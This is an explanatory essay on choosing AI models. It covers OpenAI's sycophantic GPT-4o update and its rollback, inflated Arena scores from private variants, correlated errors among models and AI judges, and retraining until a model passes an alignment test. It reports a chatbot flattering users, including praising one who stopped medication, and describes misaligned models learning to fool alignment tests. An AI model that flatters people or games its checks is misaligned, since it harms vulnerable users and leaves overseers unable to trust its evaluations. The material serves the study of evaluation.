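*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different recipe. OpenAI then tried the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety with some of its users. A version known internally as HH did best. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

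Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A member of the team said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users with over-the-top language. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them when it shouldn't.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's post-mortem, describes the evidence its managers had:

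| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes subjects such as suicide | Good enough to proceed |
| Expert testing | How the model felt to use, judged by experienced model designers | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
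| User trial | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether its testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back a version with good scores. It released HH because the trial users liked it.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says sycophancy was not explicitly on the list for hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. A written summary of how HH differed from the current version might have helped the testers identify the problem if they had only a vague unease. But if the employees are right, the team had already identified it, and the company gave the trial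 results more weight than the team's concerns.

### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained right away. When one of them mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more worrying reports. In one, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of the user for speaking their truth.

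By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. To limit the damage, that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version called GG, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes to the training, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations also made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

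The trial was poorly suited to detecting this because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. Training pushed HH towards answers that users give a thumbs up, and the trial then counted thumbs up. Ziegler and colleagues had the same problem when the same pool of labellers both trained and graded their models.

### What a single user can't see

Sycophancy is a pattern across many conversations, so it is hard to recognise from just one. Someone who hears that their business plan is brilliant doesn't know whether ChatGPT would say the same about any plan. A tester can find out immediately by proposing a deliberately terrible one. Each user in the trial saw only their own conversations, which may be why HH did well in the trial and then badly in public, where people tested it with silly questions and shared the answers.

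An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. After August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. At that rate, a trial group of 10,000 people would include seven such users. Even if a new version doubled that number, seven more unhappy users would barely change the group's approval rating.

Users harmed by a chatbot might still be happy with it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who came back every day, for many hours, while ChatGPT encouraged their delusions. A trial that measures return visits would count these users as successes. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had already surveyed more than 4,000 users and studied 981 people for a month. They found that the people who used ChatGPT the most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Frequent use is therefore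 a poor sign that a version is good for people. The findings don't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. A longer trial would identify users who grow tired of flattery, but it could still miss those who become attached to it.

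### The version OpenAI restored

GG dated from late March. In its post-mortem, OpenAI described GG's responses as "more balanced", and they were more balanced than HH's. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI restored GG anyway because returning to an earlier version would have lost GG's improvements in maths, science and coding.

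The choice that weekend was therefore between two flawed candidates. Comparing HH with GG shows how much more HH flatters people, but not how much GG does. If a company compares each new version only with the last one, its chatbot's behaviour can also drift a long way in small steps. For example, if each of five updates endorses bad ideas five percentage points more often than the version before, each comparison shows only a five-point change, but the last version endorses them 25 points more often than the original. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

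The restored version went to hundreds of millions of people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. They don't attribute each case to a particular version, so these figures can't show how much harm GG did.

### What OpenAI changed

In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised several changes to how it approves a release:

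- Problems with behaviour, including personality, deception and unreliability, can block a release in the same way as other safety risks.
- Testers' impressions can block a release even when the user trial looks good.
- A sycophancy test becomes part of the review.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI announces even small updates and lists their known limitations.

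The second promise would have stopped HH if managers had kept it despite good trial results. Outsiders can't easily check whether managers keep it. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

Later models seem to behave better. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. OpenAI has since developed its method of replaying past conversations through a candidate model before release, which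 could expose a change in tone that a fixed set of test questions misses.

None of this shows what OpenAI would do with another candidate that users love and testers distrust. The pressure that favoured HH remains. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

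OpenAI also began letting customers choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly". Like the short lists PALM produces, this lets the people affected make part of the choice. This works well for differences in taste, but a user vulnerable to flattery may well pick the most flattering option.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Companies can also get users' votes from Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and rescales the results so that a lead of 400 points means 10 to 1 odds of winning a comparison. A model that leads another by 50 points should win about 57% of their comparisons.

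A developer can test several unreleased versions under code names and later publish the score of only one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how common this was by collecting 5,864 Arena contests between January and March 2025 and asking the anonymous models who had trained them. On the main leaderboard, they identified 27 private variants from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. They identified another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for image tasks. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena.

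They also submitted pairs of Cohere's models to see how much a second attempt could help:

| Pair | Scores | Other models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1052 and 1069 | 4 |
| Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1059 and 1097 | 9 |

Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can submit the same model twice and publish only the better score benefits from the noise.

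### The winner's curse

The best score in a group tends to be too high because a candidate can come top by being good, lucky, or both. This effect, called the winner's curse, is easiest to calculate when all the candidates are equally good.

Suppose N candidates all have the same true score, μ. Each measured score equals μ plus random noise, which has a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The chance that one candidate scores below μ + z × s is Φ(z), the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above its mean. If the noise is independent, the chance that all N candidates score below that level is

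P(best score < μ + z × s) = Φ(z)^N

To find the level that the best score has an even chance of beating, set this to one half. For ten candidates, Φ(z) must be 0.5^(1/10) = 0.933, which gives z = 1.50. For 27 candidates, Φ(z) must be 0.975, which gives z = 1.95. The average is slightly higher than this midpoint, because the best score is sometimes very lucky. It is

average best score = μ + s × ∫ z × N × φ(z) × Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

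where φ is the normal density. The integral comes to 1.54 for ten candidates and 2.00 for 27. The winner is no better than the others, yet its score overstates its quality by about 1.5s or 2s.

On Arena, s depends on the number of votes. Singh and colleagues show that for evenly matched models it is about 347/√n points after n votes. The average overstatement is then:

| Equally good candidates | In units of s | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
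|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Adding candidates increases the overstatement, but slowly. Going from 10 to 50 raises it by less than half. Collecting more votes reduces it, because s is inversely proportional to the square root of n.

### Luck and real differences

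The two sides disagreed about how large the effect is in practice. In one of Singh and colleagues' simulations, testing 20 private variants raised the best score by about 50 points. Arena's analysis put the gain at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table.

The two sides disagree mostly because they counted different things. Arena's figure is for identical variants, where any gain is luck, while the researchers simulated variants that differ in quality. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting Arena's reply, objects that the simulation mixes up luck with the legitimate benefit of finding a better model. It adds that the size of the result depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ.

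Suppose 50 variants have true scores with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each gets 3,000 votes, so s is 6.3. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²) = 21 points, and the best one will be about 2.25 × 21 = 47 points above the average variant. True differences account for 20²/21², or about 91%, of the variance in the measured scores, and the same share of the winner's lead is real. The winner is therefore about 43 points better than the average variant, and its score overstates its quality by only about 4 points.

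Arena is right that the 43 points are a benefit to a developer picking a version to release, but the ranking is still an unfair way for a reader to compare companies, because it sets the best of 50 versions from one company against a single version from another. A company whose models are weaker on average can rank higher this way. The size of the real differences between a typical company's variants is unknown, because Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of the private variants they identified, and their own pair of different models is too small a sample.

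Luck in a model's first score doesn't carry over to new votes. In its reply, Arena promised to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* had extended this to every model that was first tested anonymously, though without giving a fixed number of votes. Adding 2,000 new votes to 2,000 old ones would halve the overstatement, while counting only the new votes would eliminate it.

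Singh and colleagues wanted stricter rules, including publication of every private score and a limit on the number of variants tested at once, such as three. Under the 2026 policy, companies can still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model during the test. Arena says it has always offered this to every developer, within the limits of its capacity.

### Variants that share their luck

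The calculation assumed that luck affects each candidate's score independently. This is roughly right on Arena, where different variants collect their votes in different conversations. On a leaderboard with fixed questions, closely related models tend to get the same ones right, so their scores are correlated. If that correlation is ρ, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), which falls to zero when ρ is 1.

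Yang and Chen (2026) show in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that estimates of the overstatement depend heavily on measuring that correlation properly. In one family of five models, the correlation was 0.90 across all questions pooled but only 0.46 for the score that determines the ranking. That score gives a maths test with 1,319 questions the same weight as a general test with 14,042, and the smaller test contributes 91% of the random variation. For 27 variants, a correlation of 0.90 would reduce the overstatement from 2s to about 0.6s, while a correlation of 0.46 would reduce it only to about 1.5s.

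Nobody outside a company can measure the correlation between its hidden variants. Yang and Chen therefore calculate, under different assumptions about it, how many hidden variants there could be without invalidating a published lead. In their examples, 27 related variants require the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones.

They applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average score on six benchmarks. The top model led by 2.61 standard errors, far more than the 1.64 needed for a convincing lead if the developer had tried only one variant. Under their two main assumptions about correlation, the lead would still be convincing if the developer had secretly tried as many as 13 to 17 variants, but not if it had tried 27.

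Most of the leaderboard's ranking was too uncertain for privately tested variants to matter. Even assuming no private testing, 391 of the 394 leads by one model over the next fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance, so anyone choosing between neighbouring models there is choosing mostly on noise.

The method also assumes that the developer fixed its list of variants in advance. A developer who looks at the scores, trains new variants to score higher and tests again can gain more than the calculation allows.

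### Llama 4 and the wrong measure

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Meta entered an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick in Arena, where it ranked second in April 2025. Its answers were longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. When Arena adjusted the ranking for length and formatting, the experimental version dropped to fifth. The standard version of Maverick later entered the leaderboard in 32nd place.

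Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this model was customised to optimise for human preference. Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

Voters had judged the experimental version accurately by their own taste, but it was a different policy from the standard model that developers could download. More votes would therefore not have closed the gap between second and 32nd place. For models that appear on the leaderboard before their public release, Arena's 2026 rules require the developer to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ.

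The fall to fifth place also suggests that part of the experimental version's appeal lay in its presentation. A company can train a model for whatever Arena's voters like. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data and tested them on 500 difficult prompts from the site, using an AI judge. The version trained without Arena data beat Llama 3.1 8B 23.5% of the time, and the version trained with 70% Arena data beat it 49.9% of the time, but scores on a general knowledge test did not improve. Arena objects that a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge don't represent its human voters, so the gain on the real leaderboard might be smaller. The experiment still suggests that training can make a model much better at pleasing one audience without improving its general knowledge.

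### Why more votes would not have stopped HH

A candidate's result in a user trial can be written as

measured score = quality + appeal + noise

where quality is how good the answers are for people, and appeal is whatever else they reward, such as flattery. The winner's curse comes from the noise. HH's problem was appeal, which is part of what users really prefer and so doesn't average out.

Suppose version A has a quality of 10 and no extra appeal, while version B has a quality of 8 but gains another 4 points by flattering users. B's expected score is 12, so it should beat A even though it is worse. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 2, B wins 76% of the time. Sixteen times as many votes would cut the noise to 0.5 and raise B's chance of winning to 99.8%, so a larger trial makes the wrong choice more likely.

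A fresh trial wouldn't help either, since new users would like the flattery as much as the old ones did. The company has to measure appeal separately. It could give both versions the same set of bad business plans and count how often each one praises them. But repeatedly selecting versions on such a test can produce models that pass it and still flatter users in other situations. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI was still working on its own when it released HH in April 2025.

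## Errors that all candidates share

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, but both versions flattered users. A comparison of candidates reveals fewer errors when they often fail on the same inputs. Researchers have measured this overlap across hundreds of language models and found that it is large.

### How much two candidates can hide

Suppose two candidates answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong on 10% of them. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 10% of 10%, or 1%. If 60% of one candidate's errors are also the other's, both are wrong on 6%. When both candidates are wrong on a yes-or-no question, they give the same answer, so reviewing only the questions where they disagree will miss these shared errors.

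Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between the errors is ρ, then

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance and the second is the extra overlap. With both error rates at 10%, the formula reduces to 1% + 9% × ρ.

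| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Share of each candidate's errors that disagreements expose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.56 | 6% | 40% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

If the two candidates' errors have a correlation of 0.56, the candidates disagree on 8% of questions, and each is right on half of these. A person who judged every disagreement correctly would learn that the two are equally accurate, but nothing about the 6% of questions that both get wrong. Gorbett and colleagues measured something similar in 15 open-weight models judging whether claims were true. They applied simple classifiers to each model's internal activity and found that disagreement exposed about 40% of the more accurate model's errors.

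When a question has more than two possible answers, two candidates can both be wrong and still disagree. Comparing their answers therefore misses an error only when both give the same wrong answer.

### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted those cases in the published answers from two leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected if models guessed at random |
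|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description, and compared the models' ratings with human ratings for 450 of them. The models' errors again correlated strongly.

Random guessing is a weak baseline for measuring shared errors, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. On a test of Colombian law, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

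Kim and colleagues then looked for features that predict agreement on wrong answers. On the Hugging Face data, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to agreement, and having the same base architecture added 7.6. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rose by about 5 points on Hugging Face and 13.5 on Helm, after allowing for the other features. A developer who shortlists only the most accurate models is therefore also selecting for similar mistakes.

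When two related Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. For a Google model and one from the company Writer, the figure was 99.9%, which is more surprising because the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. Anyone choosing between those two would have found almost no disagreements to examine on the questions both got wrong.

### Measuring similarity

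Two very accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). For multiple-choice questions:

observed = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o), summed over the options o

chance = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

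CAPA = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Here p₁(o) is the probability the first model gives to option o, and a₁ is the average probability it gives to the correct option, which is roughly its accuracy. A CAPA of zero means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. A higher value means their mistakes are more alike.

If two models are each right on 90% of four-option questions and always put all their probability on one option, their chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3 = 0.813. If both are right on 86% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 6%, they agree on 92%, and CAPA is (0.920 − 0.813) / 0.187 = 0.57. If they instead choose different wrong answers on that 6%, CAPA falls to 0.25. A plain correlation between errors would be the same in both cases.

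Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and its score averaged 0.84. After controlling for accuracy, it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

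This is probably because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. It may also mark down a better model for being right where the judge is wrong. An AI judge used to narrow a list of candidates could therefore leave a person with the ones whose faults it is least able to detect.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis suggested that changing the network design might not be enough to prevent it.

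### Measurements from 2026

Newer models' errors still overlap heavily. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, the same as in the 6% example. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At error rates of about 8%, any two of them would both be wrong on about 5% of response pairs, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

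On a set of comparisons about safety, the same three models were right only 71% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. By Gorbett and colleagues' formula, two such models would both be wrong on about 21% of the comparisons. Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements with the dataset's labels, but if the labels are right, comparing the two models' answers would miss most of their mistakes.

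*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to classify whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers (9%) were wrong. On the other 22 pairs that all nine missed, the models were split between the two wrong answers.

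For larger candidate sets, what matters is how often every candidate fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this rate on several kinds of question:

| Task | Models | Questions that every model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 67 | 17 of 330 (5.2%) |
| Hard programming problems | 18 | 5 of 63 (7.9%) |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 |

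Chen also removed the answer options from some of the science questions and asked models to write their own answers. All the models failed on the same 10 of 79 questions (12.7%). When models can choose from options, at least one in a large group will often guess right, so multiple-choice tests can make shared failure look rarer than it is in ordinary use. The counts are small, so the true rate for the written answers could be anywhere from 6% to 22%.

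These rates limit how accurate any choice can be. If all the candidates fail on the same 5% of inputs, even choosing the best answer for each input gives at most 95% accuracy. Choosing one policy for all inputs usually does worse. On the Colombian law test, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the best single model was right on only 90.5%.

Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often the whole set fails. Suppose three classifiers, A, B and C, label four photographs. In one case, A and B get the first wrong, A and C the second, B and C the third, and none of them the fourth. In another, all three get the first wrong, and then A alone gets the second wrong, B the third, and C the fourth. In both cases, every classifier makes two mistakes and every pair has one mistake in common, but all three fail on the same photograph only in the second case. A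 developer therefore has to measure the failures of the whole set directly.

### Hard questions or similar models

Models can fail together just because some questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. On Helm, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. On Hugging Face, a pattern remained that seemed to follow the models' developers and families. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both this paper and the earlier study by Kim and colleagues.

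This doesn't settle whether the Helm models make independent mistakes, because the analysis estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model learned the same false fact, the question about it would look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlations shrank to the level of noise, and they grew again as the researchers added models from other companies. Hossain and colleagues instead estimated difficulty from a separate group of weaker models, which left the correlation between leading models almost unchanged on the 400 response pairs.

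The cause of shared errors affects the remedy, but not how many errors a comparison misses. A model trained on different sources might correctly answer a factual question that the others got wrong, but it won't help with a question that is too hard for every available model.

### Why a common origin is the worst case

Candidates that start from one base model begin with the same knowledge and gaps. Further training may correct a false belief, but if no training example addresses it, every candidate is likely to keep it. Changing the random seed adds little variety. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same Qwen model with different seeds, and their errors correlated at 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

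Candidates trained on the same dataset can all learn the same mistake. If labellers approved of the bus driving past the covered stop sign, every policy trained on their labels would learn to drive past it, and the policies that learned best from the data would repeat the error most reliably.

A faulty reward signal is worse still, because training pushes every candidate towards the behaviour the signal overrates. Suppose a reward model scores flattering answers two points too high. If two candidates flatter equally, both scores are two points too high and the difference between them is unaffected. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that identifying an error shared by all the AI judges on a panel requires outside evidence or further assumptions, beyond the judges' scores and disagreements.

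Adding more evaluators of the same kind barely helps. If k evaluators have biases with a correlation of ρ, they remove bias about as well as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent evaluators. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of twelve evaluators trained so similarly that ρ is 0.9, which are worth about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging their scores still removes much of the random noise, so the panel's verdicts become more consistent while staying almost as biased as one evaluator's.

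However, training on preferences does not always make models more alike. When Hossain and colleagues trained three small judges with reinforcement learning, the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. A fault in the signal that all the candidates learn from is a greater danger.

### Checking the outputs on which candidates agree

The most direct remedy is for people to label a random sample of outputs on which every candidate agrees. If 1% of these outputs are wrong, the chance that a sample of n contains no error is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this must be no more than 0.05:

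n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

So a person has to check 299 outputs. The number is roughly three divided by the error rate:

| Share of agreed outputs that are wrong | Outputs to check |
|---|---|
| 6.5% (the two candidates with a correlation of 0.56) | 45 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The first row is 6.5% because those candidates agree on 92% of questions and are all wrong on 6%, and 6 divided by 92 is about 6.5%. A small sample can therefore detect a large overlap in errors, but a sample of several hundred questions could still miss a rare, dangerous shared error.

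At a dollar per label, 299 checks cost about $300. Peng and colleagues' agent records each required ten dollars and twelve minutes, and at that rate the checks would cost about $3,000 and take 60 hours. Labellers also make mistakes. If they recognise only 71% of errors, the sample has to grow to 421. If they also wrongly reject 29% of correct outputs, they will raise about 120 false alarms while finding about three real errors, and someone more reliable will have to check every flagged output.

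People are still useful here because their mistakes overlap less. Kohli's nine AI judges were worth 2.18 independent votes, and human annotators scored 5.79 on the same measure.

Software can find some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this test found 30–78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset. It misses shared errors when the models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

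A detector trained on the models' internal activity ranked the claims that the models agreed on by how likely they were to be false. Among the tenth it ranked as most suspicious, 31–48% were false, compared with 5–18% in a random sample. But the detector needs labelled examples and access to the models' internals, and it worked much worse on unfamiliar datasets. People can use it to find likely errors, but they still need a random sample to estimate how common the errors are.

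### Adding a candidate from elsewhere

Adding a candidate with a different origin turns some shared errors into disagreements, but choosing one from another company may not be enough. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, errors by leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

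Weaker models differed more. The correlation between a leading judge and a small open-weight judge was only 0.07, although the small judges were wrong about 34% of the time. Suppose a developer compares candidate A, which is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, with such a judge instead of with the similar candidate B:

| A's comparison partner | Both wrong | Disagreements to review |
|---|---|---|
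| B, wrong on 10%, correlation 0.56 | 6% | 8% of questions |
| Small judge, wrong on 34%, correlation 0.07 | 4.4% | 35% of questions |

The small judge exposes 56% of A's errors instead of 40%, but a person has to review more than four times as many disagreements, and A is right in most of them. The developer needn't release the weaker model and can use it only to flag possible errors in the stronger one.

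*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) looked for variety among models without sacrificing accuracy. It measured how differently 38 models structure their answers by testing how well pairs of answers compress together, then chose sets of five that differed most. Majority votes by these sets were wrong on 11.4 of every 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable sets. That is a useful gain for little human effort, but most of the errors remained.

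### Rejecting every candidate

Finding a shared error is of little use if the person still has to pick one of the candidates. An option to reject them all lets the person act on the finding, but using that option requires an absolute standard, such as a maximum error rate on outputs where the candidates agree.

The simplest rule is to check 299 outputs on which all candidates agree and reject the whole set if any is wrong. This rule has a 95% chance of rejecting candidates that share a 1% error rate, but it also has about a 26% chance of rejecting candidates that share an error rate of only 0.1%. Checking 473 outputs and allowing one error keeps the first chance at 95% and lowers the second to about 8%. The extra 174 labels may cost far less than training a new set of candidates. A single error that could kill someone should still be enough to reject the set, whatever the average error rate.

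Automatic rules that decline to answer when models disagree don't replace this option. Tieman and Markou found that when four of five models had to agree, their more varied sets answered fewer questions, and those answers were no more accurate than other sets' answers. Even a rule requiring all the models to agree would have accepted the 29 unanimous mistakes in Kohli's test.

Rejecting every candidate leaves the developer with the system already in use. If that system was trained with the same data or reward signal, it may have the same fault, so people should audit its outputs too before treating it as a safe alternative.

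## Retraining until a model passes an alignment test

A developer who rejects every candidate can keep training and testing new models until one passes. This takes little human judgement per model, because the choice depends mostly on the test result. How far to trust the model that passes depends on whether the developer uses the test only to discard models or also to train them.

A thought experiment from March 2025 shows why. A developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals its developers intended. A model trained with a random idea from the list has only a 10% chance of being aligned. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass. The test is easy to fool, because a very small change to a misaligned model that fails would make it pass while leaving it misaligned.

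### Discarding the failures

Suppose the developer trains 1,000 models, each with an idea picked at random. About 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. About 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those pass too. Half of the 180 models that pass are aligned, so a developer who keeps the first model to pass has a 50% chance of getting an aligned one.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds of aligned after a pass = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

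= (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.9 / 0.1) = 1

Odds of 1 to 1 are a 50% chance. The second fraction, the likelihood ratio, is 9 here and measures how well the test separates the two kinds of model.

Each model has an 18% chance of passing, so the developer will usually have to train more than one. The developer always does one run and has an 82% chance of having to start again, so the expected number of runs, E, satisfies E = 1 + 0.82 × E, which gives E = 1 / 0.18 ≈ 5.6. An unlucky developer will need more, since fifteen runs give about a 95% chance of at least one pass. At $10 billion for a very large training run, an average of 5.6 runs would cost $56 billion.

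### Training against the test

The developer could instead penalize the model during training for failing the test. Training makes whatever changes reduce the penalty, and for a misaligned model the smallest such change is one that lets it fool the test. Nearly every model then passes, whether or not it is aligned, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1 and a pass leaves the chance of alignment at about 10%.

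| Use of the test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned | Expected runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard failures | 90% | 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
| Train against the test | About 100% | About 100% | About 10% | About 1 |

The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the 10% is only a plausible estimate, since nobody can be sure how a penalty would change training.

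The same thing can happen with people. Someone who wants to give a large prize to a French speaker could stop strangers and ask them to translate a sentence. Most who succeed will speak French. But if the giver announces the sentence on a poster in advance, anyone can look up the translation, and a correct answer is no longer evidence of speaking French.

Repairing a failed model can have the same effect as a penalty. Only 10 of the 820 models that fail are aligned. If the developer adjusts one of these 820 until it passes, and the adjustments affect only what the test measures, the result has a 1.2% chance of being aligned. That is much lower than the chance for an untested model picked at random.

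Real model selection falls somewhere between the two rows of the table. Developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, rather than drawing ideas at random. They also usually want the highest score they can get, which exposes them to the winner's curse. This can overfit models to the test, but in ordinary machine learning the problem is much milder than when developers train on the test directly.

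### When good models are rare

The 50% depends on generous assumptions. Suppose only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. The odds that a passing model is aligned are then (1 / 99) × 2 = 2 / 99, or about a 2% chance. Discarding failures is still better than not testing, but a developer would be reckless to release the model on that evidence.

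Several weak tests can together provide strong evidence if their mistakes are independent. If 1% of trained models are aligned and each of seven tests has a likelihood ratio of 2, the combined ratio is 2⁷ = 128, and a model that passes all seven has a 56% chance of being aligned. But if aligned models pass each test 90% of the time and misaligned models 45%, fewer than 1% of models pass all seven, and the developer should expect to train about 118 models to get one that does. Independence is also a strong assumption, since a model that fools one test may well fool a similar one.

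### When the ideas fail together

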